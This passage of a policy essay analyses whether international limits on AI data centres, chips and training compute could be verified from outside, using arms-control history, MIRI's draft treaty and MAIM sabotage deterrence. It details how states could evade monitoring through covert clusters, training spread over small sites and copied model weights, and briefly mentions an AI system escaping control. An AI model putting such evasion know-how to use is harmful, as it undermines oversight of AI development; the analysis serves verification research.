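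A freeze on new sites would be simpler, because monitors would not have to measure anything. Any new AI data centre would be a violation, and its construction would usually be visible for months. Like SALT I, an AI freeze would probably let each side finish sites already under construction, so the parties would need a record of every unfinished site on the day they signed. Owners could still upgrade the chips in existing buildings.

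The bigger obstacle to a freeze is political. Most of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, so a freeze would preserve an American lead, as SALT I preserved a Soviet lead in launchers. China would probably object, as Senator Henry Jackson did to SALT I in 1972 when he insisted on equal numbers.

### Chip production

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Few plants can make the chips, and new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature.

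From outside, however, monitors could count plants much better than they could measure their output. A new advanced plant is a huge construction project that depends on equipment from a few suppliers. An existing plant would look the same if it exceeded its quota by 20% or switched some production from phone processors to AI chips. A cap on plants would therefore be easier to check than a cap on chips, just as launchers were easier to count than missiles.

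Checking that a plant had stopped work altogether would also be easier. An early public version of MIRI's draft treaty appeared on a website accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence. That version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, would halt AI chip production at any plant where inspectors could not track the chips. Satellites might be able to confirm that a plant had shut down, but closing one would be very expensive, and a halt would not affect chips already sold.

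### A ceiling on training compute

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the later version of MIRI's draft, sets several limits on training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run at the site |
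| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Prohibited |

Owners would also have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s could perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to break the rules by accident.

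The 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP ceiling is less compute than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025. MIRI set it low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms would get more capability from each FLOP. It cites a precedent for numerical limits, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

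Outsiders cannot directly measure the size of a training run, so they would have to work out what a country's data centres could do. The time a run takes is roughly

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, clusters of different sizes would reach possible ceilings in these times:

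| Ceiling | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A covert cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could exceed MIRI's ceiling in three days, before analysts had finished studying a suspicious image. It would need eight years to exceed a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup>, so small covert clusters would be much less worrying.

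Large permitted sites would be a greater problem. Colossus 2, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about three weeks, and from above it might appear to be serving customers as usual. Outside observation could support a training ceiling only if no permitted site, or group of linked sites, could exceed it quickly. For a single site to need eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the parties would have to cap each site at less than 1% of Colossus 2's capacity.

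Researchers are looking for ways to recognise training without reading a company's data. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers describes a program that does this from a chip's memory use and power consumption. But monitors would need to get those measurements from the hardware itself, because satellites cannot provide them.

If no such method proved reliable, owners could switch their chips off, and thermal satellites could help confirm the shutdown. Barnett would have inspectors confirm it too, and treats a shutdown as a last resort because it would also end the economic benefits of running existing models.

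### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The main objection to all these limits is that compute is a stand-in for capability. MIRI would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. MIRI's draft treaty therefore describes compute as "an available proxy". Even if monitors measured compute perfectly, a state might obtain a dangerous system without breaking the limit.

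It could do so with better algorithms and data. According to Barnett, estimates of how much these reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from 3-fold to 60-fold each year. If the factor is r, a capability that now takes C FLOP will take C/r<sup>t</sup> after t years.

Suppose that a dangerous capability now takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform in 29 days. After two years, a much smaller cluster could do the job in the same time:

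| Yearly reduction in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 11,000 |
| 10 times | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,000 |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 28 |

At the slowest rate, the cluster would be near the limit of what satellites can find. At the fastest, its chips would fit in four ordinary AI servers.

These estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different statistical assumptions could change some of them by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better data.

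Some algorithmic improvements also help large projects much more than small ones. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* attributes 91% of the total efficiency gains to two such changes, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, a covert project with a small cluster would benefit much less from better algorithms than the usual estimates suggest, and a limit on large clusters would stay useful for longer.

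MIRI's proposed treaty would restrict research as well as compute, to slow algorithmic progress. Rahman assumes that software efficiency would still improve by 50% a year under such a treaty. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would take almost six years to fall by a factor of ten, compared with about two years if efficiency tripled each year. But the research restriction would be much harder to check from outside than the limit on data centres it is meant to protect.

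*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that eight H100s were enough to develop about half of the innovations it examined. The amount of hardware used for such research was roughly doubling each year. If that trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, which is still only a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect.

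Barnett counted only the experiments reported in each original paper. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Both findings can be true, because developers may need far more compute to confirm that an idea works in a large model than to discover it. The larger tests would give monitors a better chance of noticing secret research, unless the state ran them at a permitted data centre.

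### Training spread over many small sites

A state could also split a prohibited training run among many small sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan distinguish distributed training, which uses several clusters, from decentralised training, which relies on contributions from a community. Distributed training is the greater concern for a deal between governments, because a state could secretly control all the clusters.

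Rahman simulated whether a well-funded developer could exceed various thresholds using only sites that each had no more computing power than 16 H100s. The developer had up to two years for each run.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Cost of the hardware | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty | $1.6 million | Two |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The EU's AI Act | $31 million | Dozens |
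| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | Thousands |

The EU and California laws do not ban training above these thresholds, but require developers to take safety measures or report on them.

The cost rises steeply because larger networks of sites waste more of their computing power. Rahman estimates that a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP spread over small sites would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a single data centre. The results for large runs are less certain, because the largest published run using the methods Rahman modelled took about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, roughly 1/200 of the highest threshold in the table.

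Even so, the study suggests that a low training ceiling would be hard to verify without inspectors. A site with 16 H100s would draw only about 22 kW, far too little for a satellite to detect. A network able to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need about 75,000 H100s, or roughly 0.2% of the world's AI compute, which could easily fall within the margin of error of supply-chain estimates. Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help, and recommends chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections.

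In response to this work, MIRI changed its treaty to also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of the fast memory used by AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret run at frontier scale and require five times as many sites. Satellites could not check this rule, since it depends on what is inside the servers.

### Running models for longer

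Rahman points out that running a model for longer can have the same effect as extra training. A state could therefore comply with a training ceiling and still gain some of the capability the ceiling was meant to prevent.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) concludes that record amounts of training compute are still sufficient for frontier capabilities but have become less necessary. It also mentions that developers can get around a compute ceiling by training a small model on a larger model's answers. For both reasons, it is harder to identify the most capable systems from their training compute alone.

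A cap on data centres or chips would be less vulnerable than a training ceiling, because a model also needs chips to run. Barnett notes that if running a model to get dangerous results took a great deal of computing power, only large clusters might be able to produce them. A hardware cap would therefore restrict training, experiments and heavy use together. But it would also restrict medical research and ordinary commercial services, and better algorithms would still weaken it over time.

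### Further training, automated research and use

Limits on further training would be even harder to check than a ceiling on new models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people using these models, so MIRI's draft is meant only to prevent major changes to them. But a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in three days. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains that further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, consists largely of running the model, so it can look much like permitted use.

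A ban on AI systems doing AI research would address one of the most serious concerns. IFP summarises the July 2026 letter from AI company employees as claiming that frontier companies are close to fully automating this work. But the ban would be hard to check from outside, because an AI system designing experiments runs on the same chips as one answering customers' questions, and the building looks the same in both cases.

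An outsider might instead notice the results by testing models for unexplained gains in capability, one of the checks listed in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A foreign government could test any model on public sale, but not one that a rival kept secret. Even a striking improvement would not prove that AI systems had done the research, since human researchers might have had a good idea.

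Criminal penalties might still make a ban partly effective. Scher guesses that if an agreement outlawed frontier AI research, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, mostly because people and companies usually obey the law. That would slow progress even if foreign monitors saw very little. Criminal penalties would do less to reassure rivals about secret government projects, which would worry them most.

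Limits on use are the hardest to check because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett writes that a frontier model might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If a state promised to delete a dangerous model, nobody could be sure it had destroyed every copy.

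The company running a model may notice misuse that outsiders cannot see. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic could investigate because the attackers were using its service. A government running its own copy of a model would not have to let any outside company see how the model was used.

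### The Oxford Martin study

*Verification for International AI Governance*, led by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compared several kinds of agreement. It asked whether states could verify each one today, and whether they could after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
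| Transfer AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The first three would be easier to verify than the others, but they would do little to restrain AI. The most important result for a restraint deal is that states could eventually verify rules about what data centres compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* bases this on governments cooperating, including on special equipment inside data centres.

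It gives outside observation a smaller role. Satellites and intelligence can show the broad pattern of a rival's investment in chips and power and help expose undeclared sites. The researchers doubt that even hacking could reliably and continuously show what all the computers in a rival's data centres are doing.

The study's pessimistic assumptions were that distributed training would work with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that a treaty might have to cover secret military and intelligence work. A deal that only capped large data centres would require less verification. The study's summary table does not rate such a cap, so its "no" for rules about computation does not cover limits that satellites can check.

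### The case that AI has no inventory to inspect

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, reject AI arms control altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. They write that the same model can draft a legal document in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and a protein design in the evening, "with no inspectable change in inventory".

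Rules on how AI is used, such as a ban on automated research, are hard to check from outside because changing a model's task doesn't change the hardware. A cap on data centres could be checked without knowing which task a model was doing. A new 500 MW site adds capacity whatever its owner plans to use it for.

Dodge and Hochberg also say that the hardware can't be inspected or capped. Yet they want the United States to hold China back by controlling chips, manufacturing equipment and other inputs that the United States and its allies dominate. To enforce those controls, American officials would have to find out where chips went and which plants could make them. A deal to limit hardware would require much of the same information.

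They acknowledge that current controls leak, citing a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted American chips through cloud services. The finding is a good reason to doubt that a cap on sites in China would limit all the compute available to Chinese organisations. It is also a problem for their own policy, which relies on export controls.

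Dodge and Hochberg's political objection is that American courts would enforce an AI treaty while the Chinese government ignored it. This matters most for rules that outsiders cannot check. If China built a large prohibited data centre, the United States could find out without relying on Chinese courts or officials. But Dodge and Hochberg doubt that finding out would be enough. They point to the Treaty of Versailles, whose other parties knew that Germany was violating it but did not act.

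## Whether a violation could be answered in time

The fifth premise was that detection leaves time and means to respond. Counting from the start of a violation, it holds only if

time to detect + time to decide + time for the response to work < time the violator needs to gain its advantage

An AI violation could be over in weeks, whereas violating SALT II would have taken years. The Mershon Center paper estimated that a major weapons programme took ten years or more from research to deployment. If American monitors had taken three years to notice a forbidden Soviet missile, and Washington had argued about it for another two, the United States would still have had five years to build a response.

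### How long a prohibited training run takes

Suppose a deal prohibited training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and monitors noticed one two weeks after it began. At the speed assumed earlier, about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful FLOP per second for each H100, they would have this long to respond:

| H100s used | Length of the run | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 9 months |
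| 100,000 | 29 days | 15 days |
| 500,000 | 6 days | None |

The top and bottom rows match the two ends of one MIRI researcher's guess at how many chips would escape even strict tracking. A government would have most of a year to act if the number were at the low end, but at the high end the training run would finish before anyone noticed it.

Two weeks is also optimistic. The United States took 14 months after raising concerns about Russia's INF Treaty compliance to formally find a violation, and that was only the time to decide. If detection, decision and response together took 90 days, any cluster of more than about 32,000 H100s could finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP before the response. For a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the figure is about 3,200. Satellites can reliably find only clusters of 10,000 or more, so under a ceiling of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, every covert cluster they could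 reliably find could finish a prohibited run before the response.

Finishing a training run does not immediately give a state an advantage. It still has to refine the model and use it to design weapons or do more AI research, for example, which might take months. But once the run is finished, the state can copy the model onto a portable drive, so destroying the data centre would no longer eliminate it.

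### Why construction gives more warning

A state that has to build a data centre before it can cheat gives its rival far more warning. According to Epoch AI, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting, so monitors could notice land clearing early.

They would still have some time if they missed it. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre usually starts operating about 150 days after its roof is complete, because workers have to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. The table compares four ways to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP:

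| Violation | First thing monitors might see | Time from then until the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| New site with 100,000 H100s | Land clearing | One to two years |
| The same site, noticed late | A finished roof | 6 months |
| Covert cluster of 100,000 H100s, already installed | Perhaps nothing | 29 days at most |
| Permitted site with 500,000 H100s | Nothing unusual | 6 days at most |

The biggest projects also need the most preparation. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that AI developers once needed only to rent a small amount of computing power, but to keep growing they now have to build large data centres and expand chip production, which takes several years. If only a model far beyond today's largest could upset the balance between two states, a violator would probably have to build new facilities first, which would give the other state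 some warning. If a model that existing chips can train would be enough, there would be no construction to give that warning.

The best time to catch a violation may be before any training starts. If an agreement bans new large sites, construction itself is a violation, and monitors have a year or more to deal with it. A state bound only by a ban on large training runs could build the site legally and break the rule in the last few weeks of the project.

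### If AI speeds up AI research

These times assume that the violator advances at roughly today's pace. If AI systems took over AI research, a short head start could give it a much larger advantage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Sam Altman's suggestion that AI might do "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". Research would then move 10 or 120 times faster, so a response that took six months would come after the equivalent of five or 60 years of progress at today's pace.

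Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They argue that rivals could respond in time because most projections say a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. Critics think it could take only days or weeks. Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that if progress is very fast, the rival may not notice until too late, but if it is slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate.

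Nobody has seen a full recursion, so all of these forecasts rest on little evidence. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI believed that frontier companies were close to automating their research. Negotiators who assumed a slow schedule would be rejecting the judgment of people who work on the technology. The need for chips offers some reassurance, because a small covert cluster could run far fewer automated researchers than a large data centre.

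### Iklé's question

Even early detection achieves nothing if no response follows. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US arms control agency, raised this problem before the SALT talks began, asking "After detection—what?" in a 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had already argued that the risk of detection would not deter a state unless it expected the consequences to outweigh its gains.

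According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé expected little from world opinion because "memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones. Sanctions would also be hard to sustain, because the injured country might not want to put its other policies at risk.

Iklé divided military responses to a violation into two kinds. One kind, restorative measures, returns the balance to what it would have been without the agreement. Such measures deter poorly, because a cheat gains if undetected and is no worse off than before if caught. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The loss L in the deterrence formula is then zero, so a cheat can expect to gain whenever there is any chance of escaping detection.

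Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off. But they also burden the injured country, which has to spend more on its military and accept a greater risk of an arms race. Iklé doubted that democracies would reliably take such measures. His doubt is supported by the fact that Washington complained about the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk for years but never penalized Moscow much for it.

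### What a government could do

The simplest response to a prohibited training run is to match it. If its methods were as good, a country with 500,000 H100s available could start a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP 23 days after a violator with 100,000 and finish at the same time. The United States is better placed to do this than China because it has far more computing power. But matching is a restorative measure, so it has the weakness Iklé described. It also makes sense only if the main danger is falling behind, since a second model makes things worse if nobody can control such models.

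Sanctions would be slower. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, said they were instrumental in persuading its leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. Yet North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Sanctions could only punish a training run that ends in a month, not stop it. They might still deter a violation if both governments knew the terms in advance and believed they would be enforced.

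Cutting off a violator's chip supply would work against a project that still needed chips. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But the United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has less left to withhold. And a covert cluster that already has its chips could run for years without more.

Sabotage could be quicker, but MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that it would probably only delay a project. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Malicious code could instead destroy the hardware, as the Stuxnet worm did to centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. But Stuxnet probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Losing 11% of a cluster of 100,000 H100s would lengthen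 a 29-day training run by less than four days.

A missile strike could destroy a whole building if the attacker knew which one to target, but it could also start a war between nuclear powers. Even a cyberattack carries some of that risk. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

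### Threatening sabotage in advance

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an alternative to a treaty, would use the threat of such attacks to prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. If a state sought dominance, its rivals would start with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes.

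The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to act first, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. In its simplest form it needs no treaty, although they think verification would make it more stable. They also argue that it could support a treaty, because wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them.

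Wildeford and Delaney reply that nuclear deterrence works because a launch is unmistakable and retaliation is almost certain to succeed, whereas AI progress is gradual, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps that never seem large enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. Nobody knows how destructive a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, but rivals still seem unwilling to test that threshold. That is a fair point about attacks everyone regards as hostile, but training an AI model is still a normal commercial activity.

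*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, raised a problem much like Iklé's. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, a state that halts its project bears "essentially the same costs" as one whose project is sabotaged, because either way it loses the programme. It might as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, since the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions. This is a good reason to expect the threat to cause delay, but a weaker reason to expect restraint.

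MIRI also finds the proposal circular. Supporters of the proposal say the threat of sabotage would give a state leverage to demand inspections, but the state cannot make a precise threat until it can see what its rival is doing. MIRI would set the trigger earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in data centres, because both are easier to monitor than automated research. An earlier trigger would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

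Some of the conditions that make sabotage possible may not last. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most laboratories have poor security and that data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily. These are weaknesses of big, known sites, and a covert cluster might have neither. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threatening missile strikes, which it considers dangerously unstable.

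Delaney estimated the chance that China would slow the United States in this way. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then take effective action, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance of a slowdown of six months or more. The inputs are personal judgements, but the calculation shows how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is fairly likely.

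Other researchers would rather make a rival's lead less dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, take a similar view, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If a country could withstand a rival's more capable AI for several years, as American submarines could withstand a larger Soviet missile force, it would have much longer to respond to a violation. This would help against a rival's attack but not against an AI system that escaped everyone's control.

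### Would frightened governments act?

MIRI's researchers take that second danger most seriously. In a 2023 article that *Refining MAIM* quotes, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries in a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The member of MIRI's technical governance team who guessed how many chips would escape tracking expects leaders to enforce an agreement harshly once they believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. These leaders would demand that other states accept monitoring, first using diplomacy and sanctions, and would be prepared to destroy AI infrastructure if those failed.

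Leaders have accepted enormous losses when they thought their countries' survival was at stake, so this prediction is reasonable if they come to share MIRI's fears. But the same researcher expects such leaders to accept intrusive verification too, which would make inspectors easier to get and a deal without them less necessary. A deal that relies on outside observation would be harder to make work if the two governments were only moderately worried, or if one of them were not worried at all. A state that secretly trains a prohibited model has probably decided that the danger is small or manageable.

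### Acting on doubtful evidence

A government would rarely be certain that it had found a violation. Let q be the chance that a suspicious site is really breaking the agreement, B the benefit of stopping a real violation, and H the harm done by acting against an innocent site. Acting is worthwhile when qB > (1 − q)H, or

q > H/(B + H)

The standard of evidence therefore depends on the response. Asking Beijing about a suspected violation does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. If H is a ninth of B, a 10% chance of a violation is enough to justify asking. A missile strike on an innocent data centre could kill people and start a war. If H is nine times B, the chance of a violation has to exceed 90% to justify a strike. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspicious sites, even two independent sources gave only a 77% chance, which would justify asking but not striking.

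A government that fears a rival's success would mean its own destruction will give B a huge value and may attack on weak evidence. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Each side might also attack early because it expects the other to. Waiting for better evidence would reduce the risk of a mistake, but a short training run leaves little time to wait.

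Sanctions, at least, would also require persuading other countries that a violation had occurred. Iklé thought evidence of a violation should strike the public as "authoritative and impartial", and Roberts describes how often American evidence failed that test. Many allies rejected the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and then could not convince critics that the plant had been involved in making weapons. Roberts adds that some governments find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in the punishment. Such governments could find much to dispute in evidence that a data centre was training a prohibited model.

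Hendrycks and Khoja would deal with some of this uncertainty by escalating gradually, since early, limited steps also show the rival that it has crossed a line. This requires time between steps. A training run on 10,000 H100s would leave time for questions, sanctions and perhaps sabotage, while one on 100,000 might end before the rival answered the first question. Gradual escalation suits a ban on new large sites much better. Before the building had a roof, Washington could photograph the foundations, ask Beijing to stop, and impose sanctions if it refused.

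## How much cooperation outside observation still needs

A state that wanted to reassure its rivals could declare its chips, leave its equipment uncovered or let inspectors in. States often refuse, and settle for agreements they know will miss some violations, because the access that proves compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war or an arms race.

### Why access can be dangerous

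In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If intelligence alone reveals enough, the deal needs no inspectors. Otherwise, the two sides have to find a level of access that reassures one without endangering the other, and if no such level exists, they make no deal.

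Their argument takes the form of a mathematical model in which a state can try, in each period, to build a forbidden weapon in secret. Let s be the chance that it succeeds in that period, and d the chance that its rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The rival can respond by withdrawing benefits worth V. The weapon would bring a gain of G, and each attempt costs c. Leaving out the model's discount for future payoffs, a deal without inspectors holds when

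[s + d(1 − s)]V ≥ sG − c

Suppose V is 10, G is 50 and c is 1. The rival then needs at least a 33% chance of noticing if s is 0.1, and 87.5% if s is 0.2. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore requires much closer monitoring, which makes a deal on AI harder.

The formula includes the first s because Coe and Vaynman assume that a state with a new weapon would reveal it to gain bargaining power. A state might prefer, however, to keep a powerful AI system secret. Without that s, the required chance of noticing rises from 33% to 44% in the slower case. In the faster case it rises above 100%, so no amount of monitoring would be enough.

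Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a violation would leave the states no worse off militarily than if they had never made a deal, and until then both would save the cost of arming. But Coe and Vaynman treat arming purely as a cost, whereas frontier AI also earns money, so its developers would give up more by accepting a limit.

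The historical cases fit the theory fairly well. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could track ships that took years to build. They failed to limit aircraft, which civilian factories could also make. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were, and France might then have stopped relying on British protection.

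In the 1990s Iraq blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the offices of the service that guarded him. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had in fact penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took his refusal as evidence of banned weapons that Iraq no longer had.

The trade-off cannot explain every failure. Gallagher emphasises domestic politics. Many senators who rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999 wanted the United States to be free to test, however good the monitoring was. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements mainly because neither state will accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy the other's hawks. Their explanation is more convincing for SALT II than for the test ban.

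### Where AI falls

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. The second measure matters because an inspector examining a widely used technology will also learn about much else.

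| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Intercontinental missiles since 1970: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the bottom right-hand corner, which they call the "dead zone". Military and civilian AI systems look alike, and inspectors who examined them closely enough to tell the difference could learn about many other weapons and products. The only agreement they found in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

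Their data do not test this prediction directly, because they left out components such as microprocessors. They also ask whether observers can tell military from civilian uses, but a restraint deal could ignore that distinction and cap every large data centre. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. That would have been easier to check than a ban on military vehicles alone, but it would have ruined their economies. A cap on data centres would also harm the civilian economy, though less so if it affected only the largest sites.

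AI does worse on the second scale no matter where a deal sets its limits, because the same cluster may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. Daley places large clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters are visible industrial installations, but an inspector inside one could learn a lot. This favours verification methods that don't require inspectors to enter the building.

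The two studies disagree about why the superpowers could limit missiles in 1972 but not in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that in the early 1960s the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become visibly different. If Coe and Vaynman are right, better sensors might make limits on AI possible too, but if Vaynman and Volpe are right, states might have to change how they build AI, for example by training models and serving customers in separate data centres.

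Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behaviour when a technology is in the dead zone. They acknowledge that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That delay might be tolerable under a ban on certain cyberattacks, but it would be far too long under a ban on training a dangerous model.

### Five levels of cooperation

States can choose how much help to give their rivals' monitors. The table lists five arrangements, from the least intrusive to the most.

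| Arrangement | Gap it would close | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge not to interfere or conceal | New covers over known sites | Almost nothing that satellites cannot already see |
| Measures that open sites to satellites | Whether a known site is running or shut down | The site's layout and working schedule |
| Declarations with occasional inspections | How many chips a declared site has, and of what type | Chip stocks, suppliers and shortages |
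| Six layers of checks | What the chips are computing | Anything from a yes-or-no answer to the data passing between chips |
| Whole-lab inspection | What the researchers are working on | Nearly all of a company's secrets |

**A pledge** would follow the rules of 1972, which protected satellites and banned new concealment. The Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* warned that the formal ban on interference would lapse with New START, which expired on February 5, 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). The treaty bound only the United States and Russia, so a deal with China would need its own rule in any case.

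Negotiators would have to decide what counts as concealment at a data centre. If they exempted existing practices, as in 1972, Chinese builders could keep putting substations indoors. A pledge not to conceal would not help monitors find a cluster inside a converted factory, because the building already has a roof. But if a company built a new cover over its cooling equipment, a photograph could prove the violation without evidence of what the chips were doing.

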